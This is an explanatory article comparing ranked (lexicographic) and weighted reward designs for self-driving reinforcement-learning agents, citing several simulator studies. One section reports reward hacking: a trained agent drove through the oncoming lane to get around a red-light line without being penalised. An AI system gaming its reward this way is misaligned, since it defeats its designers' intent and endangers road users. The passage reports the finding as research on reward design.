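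The third task was a busy junction from highway-env, with 10 points for arriving and a cost of 1 for each collision. Agents trained with each algorithm, lexicographic or constrained, collided about as often as an agent acting at random, but they still learned to reach their destination more often. Skalse and colleagues say that their algorithms "fail gracefully" here, since an agent that makes no progress on the first goal still improves on the second. This is a poor way for a car to fail, because it learns to make progress without learning to avoid collisions.

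### Thresholds and slack

An older approach, proposed by Gábor and colleagues in 1998, sets a fixed threshold for each goal. The agent treats all values above the threshold as equal and moves on to the next goal. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) distinguishes this threshold from slack, which is an allowed shortfall from the best available result. For example, a threshold might require arriving within 30 minutes, while slack might allow a trip up to 20 per cent longer than the fastest possible one. The designer of a driving agent could likewise set either a fixed maximum crash risk or a maximum increase in risk over the safest option.

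Earlier work by Vamplew and colleagues showed that thresholded Q-learning fails when a goal with a threshold brings rewards or penalties along the way, because it ignores what the agent has already collected. Suppose a car is allowed at most five points of danger over a drive. Whether it can take on two more at the next junction depends on how many it already has, but its value estimates cover only the future.

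Tercan and Prabhu used a small maze to show another failure. The agent's main goal is to reach the exit, which is rewarded only on arrival, and its second goal is to avoid bad squares. With discounting, only the last move has the full value. If the threshold equals that value, every earlier move falls short, so the agent concentrates on the exit and ignores the bad squares. Without discounting, every move has the full value as long as the agent can still reach the exit later, so the agent has no reason to go there. They found that slack leads to similar contradictions. A car that puts reaching its destination ahead of driving comfortably faces the same kind of problem.

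Their alternative changes the policy directly. When the agent improves a lower goal, the algorithm adjusts the direction of the update so that it does not harm higher goals that have already reached their thresholds. This solved both problematic kinds of maze, but not reliably. Seven of ten training runs found a policy that succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time in a maze with penalties along the way, and four of ten did so in a maze that rewarded the main goal only at the exit.

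*Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2018) was an early application of lexicographic learning to city driving. The simulated car approached a junction of a major and a minor road and chose among nine actions for speed and lane changes. Hand-written rules first excluded impossible lane changes. A learned estimate for safety then narrowed the options, a second learned estimate for traffic rules narrowed them further, and simple rules for speed and comfort determined the final choice.

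They rejected fixed thresholds because small errors in a neural network can push a safe action below the threshold. With a threshold of −0.2 and a discount factor of 0.99, their formula tolerates errors of only about 0.002. Instead, they allowed some slack, accepting any action whose safety value was at most 0.2 below the best. Since a collision scored −1, this could allow up to 20 percentage points of additional crash risk in a single decision. They adjusted the slack by hand before testing.

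Three agents were trained for up to 30 hours and then tested on 1,000 random drives. The third estimated the danger from each nearby vehicle separately and used the worst estimate.

| Agent | Collisions | Failures to yield | Turns from the wrong lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Lexicographic | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Lexicographic, each vehicle separately | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

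Li and Czarnecki tried other weights for the first agent but found none that were significantly better. But the lexicographic agents also had separate networks for safety and traffic rules and got help from hand-written rules, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the ranking. Estimating the danger from each vehicle separately then cut collisions by another two-thirds without changing the order of the goals. The best agent still crashed about once in 28 drives.

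Deshpande, Vaufreydaz and Spalanzani (2021), in *Navigation in Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians*, made the slack proportional to the best action's safety value. Their method ranks safety above speed and keeps every action whose safety value is at least a set fraction of the best. This works when the values are positive but fails when the best value is negative. If the best action has a value of −10 and the fraction is 0.9, the cut-off is −9, and even the best action is rejected.

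### When no two risks are equal

Suppose one route has a crash risk of 1.0 in a million and another 1.1 in a million. Strict priority requires the car to take the first route even if that route takes an hour longer. The difference is one crash in ten million drives. If every crash killed one person, the reduction in risk from the extra hour would be worth $1.16 at the US government's value of $11.6 million per life.

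No agent could learn this difference from crashes anyway, because it would have to drive each route about 840 million times to separate the two risks by two standard errors. With less data, which route looks safer depends largely on estimation errors, and travel time never affects the choice.

A tolerance solves the immediate problem. If the car treats all risks within 0.5 in a million of the lowest as equal, both routes qualify and it takes the faster one. But it now accepts more risk to save time, which strict priority was supposed to prevent. It would also accept an additional risk of 0.4 in a million to save one second but refuse 0.6 in a million to save a day, whereas a collision penalty would trade risk against time at the same rate in both cases.

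Small tolerances also add up. If a car makes one decision per second for ten minutes and uses the full 0.5 in a million each time, it adds a risk of about 300 in a million, or one crash in 3,300 drives. The human rate of one crash in 80,000 trips is 12.5 in a million. For the car to stay within that rate, the tolerance could be no more than about 0.02 in a million per decision, even if the safest actions carried no risk.

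Another odd effect of slack is that an option the car doesn't use can change its choice between two others, because the cut-off depends on the safest option available. Suppose a car can take a slow route with a risk of 1.0 in a million or a fast one with a risk of 1.4. With a slack of 0.5, the cut-off is 1.5, and the car takes the fast route. If it can also stay parked, at a risk of 0.7, the cut-off drops to 1.2, which excludes the fast route, and the car takes the slow one. A fixed threshold avoids this, but brings back the failures of thresholded learning.

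Abouelazm and colleagues tested two tolerances in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. Their network estimates the whole distribution of returns for each action and goal, not just the average. From these distributions they build an ideal one, which takes the best return of any action at each level of luck, from worst to best. An action's score is its average distance from this ideal, and two actions count as equal if their scores differ by no more than the tolerance. The agent filters actions this way for each goal in order of priority, then picks at random from those that remain.

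They compared this agent with one trained on a weighted sum that used the weights from their 2025 work. They tested both agents at junctions in CARLA that neither had encountered in training.

| Traffic density | Agent | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Weighted sum | 24.8% | 73.7% |
| 0.5 | Ranked, tolerance 0.4 | 21.7% | 76.3% |
| 0.5 | Ranked, tolerance 0.2 | 17.5% | 81.6% |
| 0.75 | Weighted sum | 47.2% | 51.3% |
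| 0.75 | Ranked, tolerance 0.4 | 40.3% | 58.0% |
| 0.75 | Ranked, tolerance 0.2 | 31.4% | 67.9% |
| 1.0 | Weighted sum | 53.8% | 43.4% |
| 1.0 | Ranked, tolerance 0.4 | 51.2% | 45.5% |
| 1.0 | Ranked, tolerance 0.2 | 35.3% | 63.7% |

In the densest traffic, the ranking made little difference with the looser tolerance, but with the tighter tolerance it cut collisions by about a third compared with the weighted sum. The car also reached its destination more often, so the stricter ranking had not made it freeze. Abouelazm and colleagues didn't test tolerances below 0.2, so it is unclear at what point the car would become too cautious. They apply the tolerance to values rescaled by their spread, so 0.2 doesn't correspond to any fixed crash risk.

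How the agent compared actions mattered at least as much. When it ranked them by the average of their worst outcomes, a common measure for cautious decisions, the collision rate in the densest traffic rose to 73.8 per cent. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute this to the information lost when a single number replaces the whole distribution. Leaving risk and lane keeping unranked against each other gave nearly the same results as the full ranking, as long as training used the same order.

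### The axiom that strict priority gives up

Decision theory offers a precise account of how strict priority differs from a large penalty. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that preferences between gambles can be expressed as the expected value of a single number, called utility, exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness**: of any two gambles, at least one is as good as the other.
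- **Transitivity**: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence**: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity**: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Consider a choice between arriving an hour late for certain and hurrying, which leads either to arriving on time or to a fatal crash. The continuity axiom implies that hurrying is exactly as good as being late at some probability of a crash. Such a probability exists for any finite collision penalty, but not under strict priority for avoiding collisions.

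Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards: An Axiomatic Framework for Lexicographic MDPs*, keep continuity among safe outcomes but drop it between safe and unsafe ones. They replace it with an axiom called Safety First, which ranks a gamble with any chance of an unsafe outcome, however small, below every gamble with none.

Hausner had shown in 1954 that preferences without continuity still have expected utilities, but that these are lists of numbers in lexicographic order. His theorem doesn't fix the length of the list. Shakerinava and colleagues proved that under Safety First two numbers are enough:

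utility of a safe outcome = (0, u)
utility of an unsafe outcome = (−1, 0)

The average of the first number over a gamble is the probability of safety minus 1, so the gamble with the higher probability of safety is always better. If two gambles are equally safe, the one with the higher expected utility among its safe outcomes is better.

A driving agent collects rewards step by step, so it needs a rule for combining the present reward with the rest of the drive. Let s be the probability that the rest of the drive is safe, r the reward for the present step, and V the second number for the rest of the drive. The combined value is

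(s − 1, s × r + γ × V)

If the car earns 2 points now, has a 90 per cent chance of finishing safely and expects 40 points from the rest of the drive, the second number is 0.9 × 2 + 40, or 41.8, without discounting. The present reward is multiplied by the chance that the drive ends safely, so a car that crashes halfway keeps none of its progress. Under most of the reward functions that Knox and colleagues examined, it would keep about half.

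The agent has to track both its probability of staying safe and its expected reward, because either one alone leads to mistakes. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that moves through a small network of states, some of which carry a 10 per cent chance of disaster at each move. From one starting point, the left route is safer and the right route brings more reward, so the agent should go left. From another, both routes are equally safe, so it should go right for the reward. An agent that knew only the rewards would make the wrong choice at the first point, and one that knew only the probability of safety could not choose at the second. A weighted sum with a fixed penalty can produce the correct choice at both points in this network, but a large enough reward on the right route would reverse the first choice.

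Strict priority also keeps a convenient property of ordinary reinforcement learning. In a finite problem, some policy without random choices is best from every starting point. In a constrained problem, the best policy may depend on where the agent starts and may have to choose at random, as in the mixture of two policies with costs of 12 and 5. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that constrained problems violate the independence axiom as well as the continuity axiom. However, their theorem assumes that every component of the value is discounted, and the probability of safety in the formula above is not.

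*Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) converts a ranked task into one reward function. It gives a value of minus infinity to any action that falls short of the best action on a higher-priority goal by more than a set tolerance. The remaining actions keep their values for the lowest-priority goal. This appears to contradict the claim that a single number cannot express strict priority, but the method uses minus infinity, which is not an ordinary number, and applies it only after the tolerance has sorted actions into permitted and forbidden ones.

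The method of Rietz and colleagues always leaves the safest action available. By contrast, an infinite penalty for the collision itself would give every action in traffic an expected return of minus infinity, because every action carries some crash risk. An action with a 1 per cent risk would then score the same as one with a 50 per cent risk. Rietz and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots, not on cars.

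Shakerinava and colleagues also compare strict priority with penalties and constraints in a path-planning example, where the shortest path to a target crosses an unsafe region. A penalty or a limit above zero can let the agent cut through the region, while strict priority or a limit of exactly zero sends it around. The example includes a completely safe path to the target, but a car in traffic almost never has one. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that strict priority suits only goals that nobody would trade against each other, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

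## How agents trained with these rewards drive

Researchers have tried strict priority for collision avoidance only in fairly small experiments. The largest training runs use a weighted sum of rewards, with collision penalties no larger than the reward for reaching a few waypoints, and some of the resulting agents rarely crash. When one does crash, the collision weight may be too low, the reward may lack a term for something important, the agent may not have finished learning, or other road users may behave in ways it never encountered in training. A larger collision penalty directly addresses only the first of these causes.

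### One policy, many weights

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving agent trained at Apple in a simulator called Gigaflow. The agent learned entirely through self-play, on eight virtual maps that the simulator stretched and mirrored into 128 variants. One network controlled up to 150 road users at once. One training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors.

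The main reward terms are simple. The last column shows the weights that the researchers chose for their long safety test.

| Event | Reward or penalty | Weight in training | Weight in the safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 | Fixed | Fixed |
| Collision | −(weight + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Leaving the road | −weight | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Crossing the stop line at a red light | −weight | 0 to 1 | 1 |
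| Exceeding a comfort limit | −weight per step, for each limit | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 |

Much smaller terms cover lane position, direction, reversing, keeping moving and time.

Gigaflow uses reward conditioning and gives every vehicle new random weights in each episode. The network learns to take risks when the collision weight is near 0 and to drive carefully when it is near 3. Vehicles cannot observe each other's weights, so each must be ready for both careful and reckless neighbours. The simulator also makes up to 5 per cent of vehicles occasionally blind to others and causes up to 10 per cent to brake sharply for no reason. It leaves these vehicles' experience out of the training data, so the policy learns to cope with such drivers but not to imitate them.

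Reward conditioning avoids the separate training runs that make a full grid search so compute-intensive, but the designer still has to choose each weight's range before training and its final value afterwards.

### Three million kilometres between incidents

In the safety test, vehicles with the careful weights drove an average of more than three million kilometres before one of them hit something or left the road. That is 17.5 years of continuous driving, and more than three times the average distance between police-reported crashes for human drivers in the United States.

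This result is surprising given the collision penalty alone, since a crash at 10 m/s loses the agent only 4 points, which it can earn back at four waypoints. But a modest penalty can be enough, because careful driving seldom delays the car by much. Gigaflow is the strongest evidence that, with enough training, a roughly correct order of goals can matter more than the exact size of the penalty.

The test conditions were favourable, however. All the other vehicles were copies of the agent with the same weights for careful driving, and the researchers had removed the random variation in how vehicles respond to the controls. The agent made 15 decisions per second, compared with about three in training. Each vehicle also perceived itself as 10 cm larger on every side than its real size, a safety margin that did not come from the reward.

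The agent crashed more often in other traffic than among copies of itself. In Waymax, a simulator that starts from scenes recorded by Waymo, the other vehicles follow a simple car-following rule. The agent had 187 collisions in 44,097 eight-second scenes. Most were unavoidable, because another vehicle swerved into the agent's car or the scene began with two road users already overlapping. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged five to be avoidable and the agent's fault. That is one such collision per 20 hours of driving, compared with one incident of any kind per 17.5 years among copies. Part of the gap comes from errors in the recorded data and from the short, busy scenes.

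On nuPlan's Val14 scenes with reactive traffic, the agent scored 93.8. CaRL's best version scored 93.1 with a quite different reward, so more than one reward can produce good results on this test.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also examined which weights affect the car's path. They drew 200 random sets of weights, ran the agent with each set through nuPlan scenes and measured how well each weight predicted the path. The preferred position within the lane had the most influence, followed by how close the car had to come to its waypoints. Lane centring, comfort and two weights for direction came next. The collision weight was not among these six. This suggests that in ordinary traffic the lower-ranked goals determine most of what a passenger would notice. It does not show that the collision weight is unimportant, because the analysis measured effects on paths, not crashes.

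### A partial reproduction in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce the approach for a car they eventually want to drive in Tartu. Their reward closely follows Gigaflow's, but their networks are about a tenth the size. The better network, a transformer, trained on 57 years of driving. The table compares it with Gigaflow's agent on three sets of CARLA routes.

| Routes | Agent | Driving score | Vehicle collisions per km | Red-light violations per km | Stop-sign violations per km |
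|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 | Tartu | 29 | 0.02 | 2.20 | 0.73 |
| Leaderboard 1.0 | Gigaflow | 93 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| LAV | Tartu | 17 | 0.04 | 3.66 | 2.13 |
| LAV | Gigaflow | 99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Longest6 | Tartu | 23 | 0.10 | 2.82 | 0.64 |
| Longest6 | Gigaflow | 92 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The Tartu agent hit other vehicles about as often as Gigaflow's did, despite training on less than a hundredth as much experience. It scored low mainly because it broke traffic rules and left routes unfinished. It often took a wrong turn when stopped vehicles blocked the way to its next waypoint, or stopped halfway through a tight bend. Gigaflow's agent had the advantage of training on variants of CARLA's maps.

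Once the weight on leaving the road was above about 0.25, its exact value hardly mattered in training, so the designer did not need to tune it further.

A collision between vehicles depends on both drivers. In 8 per cent of these collisions both drivers were careless, with a weight below 0.1, although such pairs make up only 1 per cent of the traffic. If the 49 per cent of collisions that involved a careless driver includes these, pairs with one careless driver crashed about 3.6 times as often as pairs with none, and pairs with two about 13 times as often. Careless vehicles could drive on after a collision and crash again, which probably inflates these figures. When one driver was careless, the weight of the other made little difference. A car that ranks collision avoidance first can therefore still have many collisions if the drivers around it do not.

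### A red light with a way round it

Sisask and colleagues examined 110 of the red-light violations. In about 16 per cent of them the agent was reward hacking, earning reward in a way that satisfies the written rule but defeats its purpose. The simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and the agent loses points for crossing the line while the line is red. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane, so the agent learned to pull into that lane, drive around the line and go through the junction on red without a penalty.

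The red-light weight was already at its maximum in these tests. Neither doubling it nor moving red lights up the ranking would have helped, because the violation was counted as zero and the penalty would have stayed at zero. Sisask and colleagues propose a further penalty for driving through the junction itself while the light is red, so that agents could no longer avoid being penalised. As far as they can tell, Gigaflow modelled lights in much the same way, and they do not know why its agent ran very few red ones.

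The other 84 per cent or so of the violations arose because the reward and CARLA define a violation differently. The agent had crossed the line before the light turned red but had not fully entered the junction. CARLA counts this as a violation, but the agent's reward permits it, so training did not teach the agent to avoid it.

Discounting causes a different weakness at long red lights. Gigaflow's agent had a discount factor of 0.999 per 0.3-second step. If its future rewards are worth 4 points, waiting lowers that value by 0.13 points over ten seconds and by 1.3 points over two minutes. The largest penalty for running the light is 1 point, so the agent would gain by running a long light.

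Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights to ten seconds in training, so the agent never had the chance to learn that running a longer one would bring more reward. As a result, the finished agent also waited at the much longer lights in the benchmarks. The designers had corrected a fault in the reward by choosing what the agent experienced, and further training with realistic lights might undo that correction.

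### Goals that nobody put in the ranking

The map of Tartu marks stop signs and give-way signs with the same kind of line. Give-way signs are much more common there, so Sisask and colleagues treated every line as a give-way sign and did not penalise the agent for crossing it. They watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62 per cent of them, there was no other vehicle to give way to. In 24 per cent, the agent stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In 14 per cent, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

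The collision penalty had thus taught the agent to give way when a crash was likely, which serves much of the purpose of a stop sign but does not fulfil the legal duty to stop. The agent also did not learn which vehicle should give way. The researchers staged 63 encounters between a vehicle on a main road and one coming from a side road with a line across it. None ended in a collision, but in 59 per cent the vehicle on the main road gave way. Hiding the lines changed the outcome of only one encounter. Copies of the same policy can settle such encounters by their own convention, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

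The agent shows the same pattern with pedestrians. It stopped in 39 per cent of the 64 scenes where someone was waiting at a crossing, although it received no reward for stopping. When the pedestrian was already walking, the agent stopped in 14 per cent of scenes, passed behind them in 71 per cent and drove across in front of them in 15 per cent. Passing behind someone avoids a collision and saves time, so this reward gives the agent little reason to stop. Many pedestrians in training crossed on fixed paths without reacting to traffic, which may be why the agent sometimes stopped for people who were only waiting.

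The car reliably followed some rules that were not written into its rewards. In 128 scenes where it started in the wrong lane for its turn, it changed lanes in time in all but one. Turning from the wrong lane means cutting across other vehicles, so the collision penalty discourages it. Avoiding collisions can therefore also meet a goal that is missing from the ranking, but the designer can't rely on this when the car can neglect that goal without causing a collision, as when it drives past a pedestrian waiting at a crossing.

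### Traffic that is not a copy

The low collision rates of self-play agents may depend on all the vehicles having the same driving habits. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* with a benchmark called BehaviorBench. They selected 1,000 especially interactive scenes from Waymo's recordings, with merges, blocked lanes and turns across traffic, and changed only what controlled the other vehicles.

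Their main agent earned 1 point for reaching its goal. It lost 0.5 points for leaving the road, and 0.5 points plus a tenth of its speed for a collision. The table includes only collisions that were the agent's fault.

| Other vehicles | At-fault collisions | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the agent | 0.5% | 96.9% |
| Agents with aggressive weights | 0.9% | 96.2% |
| Agents with normal weights | 3.4% | 88.8% |
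| Rule-based car-following | 4.0% | 80.2% |
| Network that imitates human drivers | 4.6% | 81.5% |
| Agents with cautious weights | 5.9% | 76.0% |
| Replayed human drivers | 21.2% | 63.7% |

The agent crashed about 40 times as often among replayed human drivers as among copies of itself. Replayed vehicles cannot react, so real drivers might have avoided some of these crashes by braking. But the crash rate was also eight times as high among rule-based vehicles, which do react to the car ahead, as among copies. Cautious traffic was more dangerous for the agent than aggressive traffic. The agent drives assertively, so it may have learned to count on others to clear its path quickly.

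Distelzweig and colleagues also trained an agent with a more complex reward, which added terms for comfort, lane position and direction. Its collision weight was 3, six times that of the simple reward. Both agents had low collision rates against self-play traffic and much higher ones against rule-based traffic, and the gap was larger with the complex reward. Training for up to 100 billion steps did not steadily narrow the gap. The rewards differed in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the collision weight, but a much higher weight clearly did not close the gap. The penalty discourages crashes that the agent can foresee, which excludes those it fails to foresee because it misjudges what another driver will do.

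Leaving terms out of the simple reward also affected how the agent drove. On a comfort scale from 0 to 100, it scored between 25 and 30 in these scenes, while a rule-based planner scored between 84 and 91. The planner had few at-fault collisions, but it reached its goal in at most 35 per cent of the scenes because it cannot change lanes.

Distelzweig and colleagues combined a rule-based planner with a trained agent. The planner drives unless all 15 of its candidate paths fail. A program then simulates each of the agent's eight most likely actions for one second and picks the best. In rule-based traffic, this cut the at-fault collision rate from 4.0 to 0.5 per cent, but the car reached its goal only 66.7 per cent of the time, down from 80.2. In traffic replayed from recordings of human driving, the collision rate fell only to 14.6 per cent.

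Gigaflow's random weights are another remedy because they expose the agent to many driving styles during training, but they do not cover every kind of behavior. *SHRED* (2026) points out that Gigaflow's pedestrians and cyclists move by the same equations as its cars and choose their destinations in the same way. *SHRED* instead trains each kind of road user with its own dynamics, goals and rewards.

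### Half an hour of human driving

Learning from human drivers is a more direct way to prepare an agent for human traffic. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human driving to give the agent an extra reward for human-like behaviour. Cornelisse and colleagues (2026) asked how little data would be enough.

The researchers first train a small network to imitate recorded drivers. They then train the agent by self-play with their plain reward, which deducts 1 point for a collision and 1 point for leaving the road. An extra term in the training objective penalises the agent when its action probabilities differ from the imitator's. The reward stays the same, so any difference in driving comes from this term. The table gives results for 10,000 unseen scenes.

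| Human data | Collisions among copies | At-fault collisions, replayed humans | All collisions, replayed humans | Left the road, replayed humans | Success, replayed humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

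Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, with no change to the collision penalty. But the agent also left the road more than twice as often, so its overall success rate hardly changed. The combined rate of collisions and road departures went from 3.3 to 3.4 per cent, and since the reward deducts a point for either, the agent's reward did not improve. The result is an improvement only if hitting another road user is considered worse than leaving the road, as most people would consider it.

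The remaining crashes were also milder for the agent trained with human data. In the 10,000 scenes, the fastest at-fault impact changed a vehicle's speed by 14.8 m/s without human data and by 7.4 m/s with it. The share of impacts above 15 mph (6.7 m/s), where serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23.3 to 2.0 per cent. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the published average for the agent without human data, 2.10 m/s, is too low to fit its published distribution. The reward deducts one point for any crash, regardless of speed, so a penalty for severity cannot explain the improvement.

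A likely reason is that the agent without human data rushed, because discounting makes an early arrival worth more. It finished its drives in 38 steps on average. The agent with human data took 64 steps, kept larger gaps and gave way more at junctions. The designer could have tried to get some of this behavior with extra reward terms, but would have had to list and weight each one.

Another of their experiments changed the traffic but kept the reward the same. Agents that trained directly among replayed humans had at-fault collision rates of 0.2 to 0.3 per cent in that traffic, but 0.8 to 1.2 per cent among copies of themselves. Agents thus did best in the kind of traffic they had trained in. Close interactions remained difficult even with human data, and the at-fault rate in the 200 hardest scenes was 2.1 to 2.8 per cent.

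### Choosing the weights after training

Rowe and colleagues extended reward conditioning to a car that drives from camera images. They first trained a teacher by self-play, with random reward weights and exact information about the scene. A larger network, the student, then learned from simplified images to plan the paths the teacher would take. Both received the same reward weights as input, so the student learned a range of driving styles, from aggressive to cautious, instead of a single compromise. The researchers then adapted the student's vision to real camera images and left the part that plans the path unchanged.

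In HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator, the car trained by self-play had an average impact speed of 1.95 m/s, compared with 5.27 m/s for the same kind of network trained to imitate human drivers. Its overall score was also slightly higher (38.5 against 35.7). In the most extreme scenes, where other vehicles try to cause a crash, it scored lower (21.6 against 32.5) because it gave way to these vehicles and often got stuck, while the imitator drove fast enough to escape them. The test shows that cautious driving can lower a car's score while making its crashes less severe, but it does not show what any particular reward weight contributed, because the two cars were trained by entirely different methods.

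Someone still has to choose the weights for the finished car. For their safety test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set the weights for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights to the maximum, but left comfort in the middle of its range. Sisask and colleagues set every weight to its maximum, which raises the weights for lower-priority goals along with the weight for avoiding collisions. In their reward, crossing a red line then loses 1 point and a collision at walking pace loses only about 1.1.

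In BehaviorBench, the cautious agents crashed slightly more often than the normal ones when driving among rule-based vehicles. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest that hesitating in dense traffic can provoke collisions. The reward weights may be another reason. Both types of agent have a collision weight of 3, but the cautious ones lose twice as much for discomfort. If a car brakes harder than 3 m/s² for two seconds, the deceleration penalty is 2 points with the cautious weights and 1 with the normal ones. A collision at 5 m/s loses 3.5 points with either, so the cautious agents gain less by braking hard to avoid one. The aggressive agents, with a collision weight of 0.2, crashed most.

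### Finding the cause of a crash

These experiments suggest how a designer could trace a crash to its cause. If the agent is reward-conditioned, the designer can easily check the weights by replaying the scene with a higher collision weight and seeing whether the agent still crashes. This check works only within the range of weights used in training. If the agent still crashes at the top of that range, the collision weight is probably not the main problem.

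When a reward lacks a needed term, the designer can calculate and compare the returns of a bad drive and a correct one. A car that gets around a red light by using the oncoming lane incurs no red-light penalty and arrives sooner than a car that waits, so its return may well be higher. More training would then only make the agent better at getting around the light.

If driving correctly has the higher return but an agent fails to learn it in familiar traffic, its learning is incomplete. Gigaflow's agents, whose reward stayed the same throughout training, showed this in a test where several motorway lanes merge into one. After 100 million training steps, they left their lanes and crashed. After ten billion, they sometimes merged from the far lane, and after 100 billion, every vehicle got through without incident.

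Filtering the training data can also help. Gigaflow discards about 80 per cent of its data, mostly uneventful driving in which the outcome matched the value function's estimate. In a shorter training run without this filter, the CARLA score levelled off at a lower value, and the agents failed to reach up to 5 per cent of their goals in time.

If the agent handles a scene well among copies of itself but crashes when other drivers replace them, as in BehaviorBench, the likely cause is unfamiliar traffic. The remedy is then to vary the traffic in training or add human data.

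Sisask and colleagues list 15 collisions between their agent and other vehicles in CARLA. Five were side-swipes, and three happened while the agent was overtaking in the oncoming lane. In two, it failed to give way at a four-way stop, perhaps because its reward has no term for right of way, or because the copies of itself it trained with would have given way. In the other five, another vehicle ran into the agent from behind or head-on, or the scene began with a collision. The agent also occasionally hit light poles, which the researchers had left out of its observations, so no reward could have taught it to steer around them.

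## Should collision avoidance outrank everything else?

Many crashes in these experiments had causes that no ranking of goals could fix, such as traffic unlike any in the agent's training. A ranking matters when the agent can predict the results of its options and must sacrifice one goal for another. Whether collision avoidance should always take priority in such cases is partly a moral question, and the answer depends on how small a collision risk still counts.

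### The case for putting it first

A passenger who arrives ten minutes late can usually recover from the delay, and the operator can refund the fare, but a death is irreversible. The person put at risk is also often someone who doesn't benefit. If a robotaxi pulls out around a van to save its passenger half a minute, an oncoming cyclist shares the risk without gaining anything or having agreed to it. A weighted sum allows the time saved to offset the cyclist's risk, while strict priority for collision avoidance rules out that tradeoff.

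Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving also put people first. A former constitutional judge chaired it, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, an auxiliary bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its 2017 report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*, contains 20 rules. One places the protection of people above all considerations of usefulness. Under another, a car that can no longer avoid a dangerous situation must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person.

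The commission recognized that the rule could sometimes cause serious harm. Hitting a road tanker instead of a pedestrian might cause an oil spill, and damage to the power grid could black out a whole city. The commission still kept the rule because it considered a workable rule that prevents the most accidents in most cases better than a more refined one that engineers cannot yet implement.

A ranking is also easier to inspect than a table of weights. Censi and colleagues report that nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, and they estimate that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They would sort these into about a dozen groups, with human safety at the top and comfort and progress at the bottom, and they consider the order in between open to discussion. A legislator can read such a list and object to its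 order, and a company can explain after a crash which rule its car followed and why.

Strict priority also limits the damage from mistakes in the lower-priority terms. In the earlier example of the van, a crash loss of 1,600 points limited the car to a crash risk of 1 per cent. If a programming error multiplies the 20-point progress reward by ten, the limit rises to about 12 per cent. Under strict priority, the same error cannot make the car accept more risk. Censi and colleagues rely on the same protection for rules learned from driving data, even if someone has tampered with the data.

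A strict ranking protects collision avoidance only from errors in the lower-ranked rules. If the car's camera mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, the error affects the top rule, and the car will wait until the shadow moves, however long that takes. With a weighted sum, the growing penalty for delay would eventually outweigh the perceived risk of a collision, and the car would drive on.

### The risk in every trip

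Every trip carries some risk of a crash. Under the Safety First axiom of Shakerinava and colleagues, any chance of an unsafe outcome, however small, outweighs any reward. If staying parked is even slightly safer than driving, a car that followed this axiom exactly would never set off. The car would be doing what its designer had asked, whereas freezing is a failure of training.

People accept some risk to save time whenever they set a speed limit above walking pace. Suppose a child steps into the road 13 metres ahead of a car whose driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². At 30 km/h, the car stops after 12.7 metres. At 50 km/h, it travels 13.9 metres before the driver brakes, so it hits the child at full speed. A town that allows 50 km/h gives up this protection so that a ten-kilometre trip can take 12 minutes instead of 20.

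Governments make such trades openly. The U.S. Department of Transportation uses both a value for preventing deaths and a value for travel time to evaluate some new rules, according to its *Economic Values Used in Analyses*. A society that refused all such trades would have to give up motor traffic. Particular trades can still be wrong, and the town may well be wrong to allow 50 km/h.

The German commission did not put collision avoidance above everything else either. It would license automated cars if they could be expected to do less harm than human drivers, and it accepted whatever risk remained after engineers had done what was technically possible. Discussing whether drivers should be able to overrule the car, the commission wrote, "There is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom."

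A separate problem is that "collision" covers both a scraped bumper and a death. Suppose one path carries a 1.0 in a million risk of touching a bollard at walking pace, and another a 0.9 in a million risk of killing a cyclist. A car that puts avoiding collisions strictly first, regardless of severity, would take the second path because its collision risk is lower. The commission's preference for damaging property over injuring people would prevent this. So would measuring collisions by the energy they transfer to human bodies.

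Stopping or pulling over can also do harm. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is normally cautious after a crash, but here it made her injuries worse. Earlier that year, the city's fire department had complained that stopped robotaxis were getting in the way of its crews.

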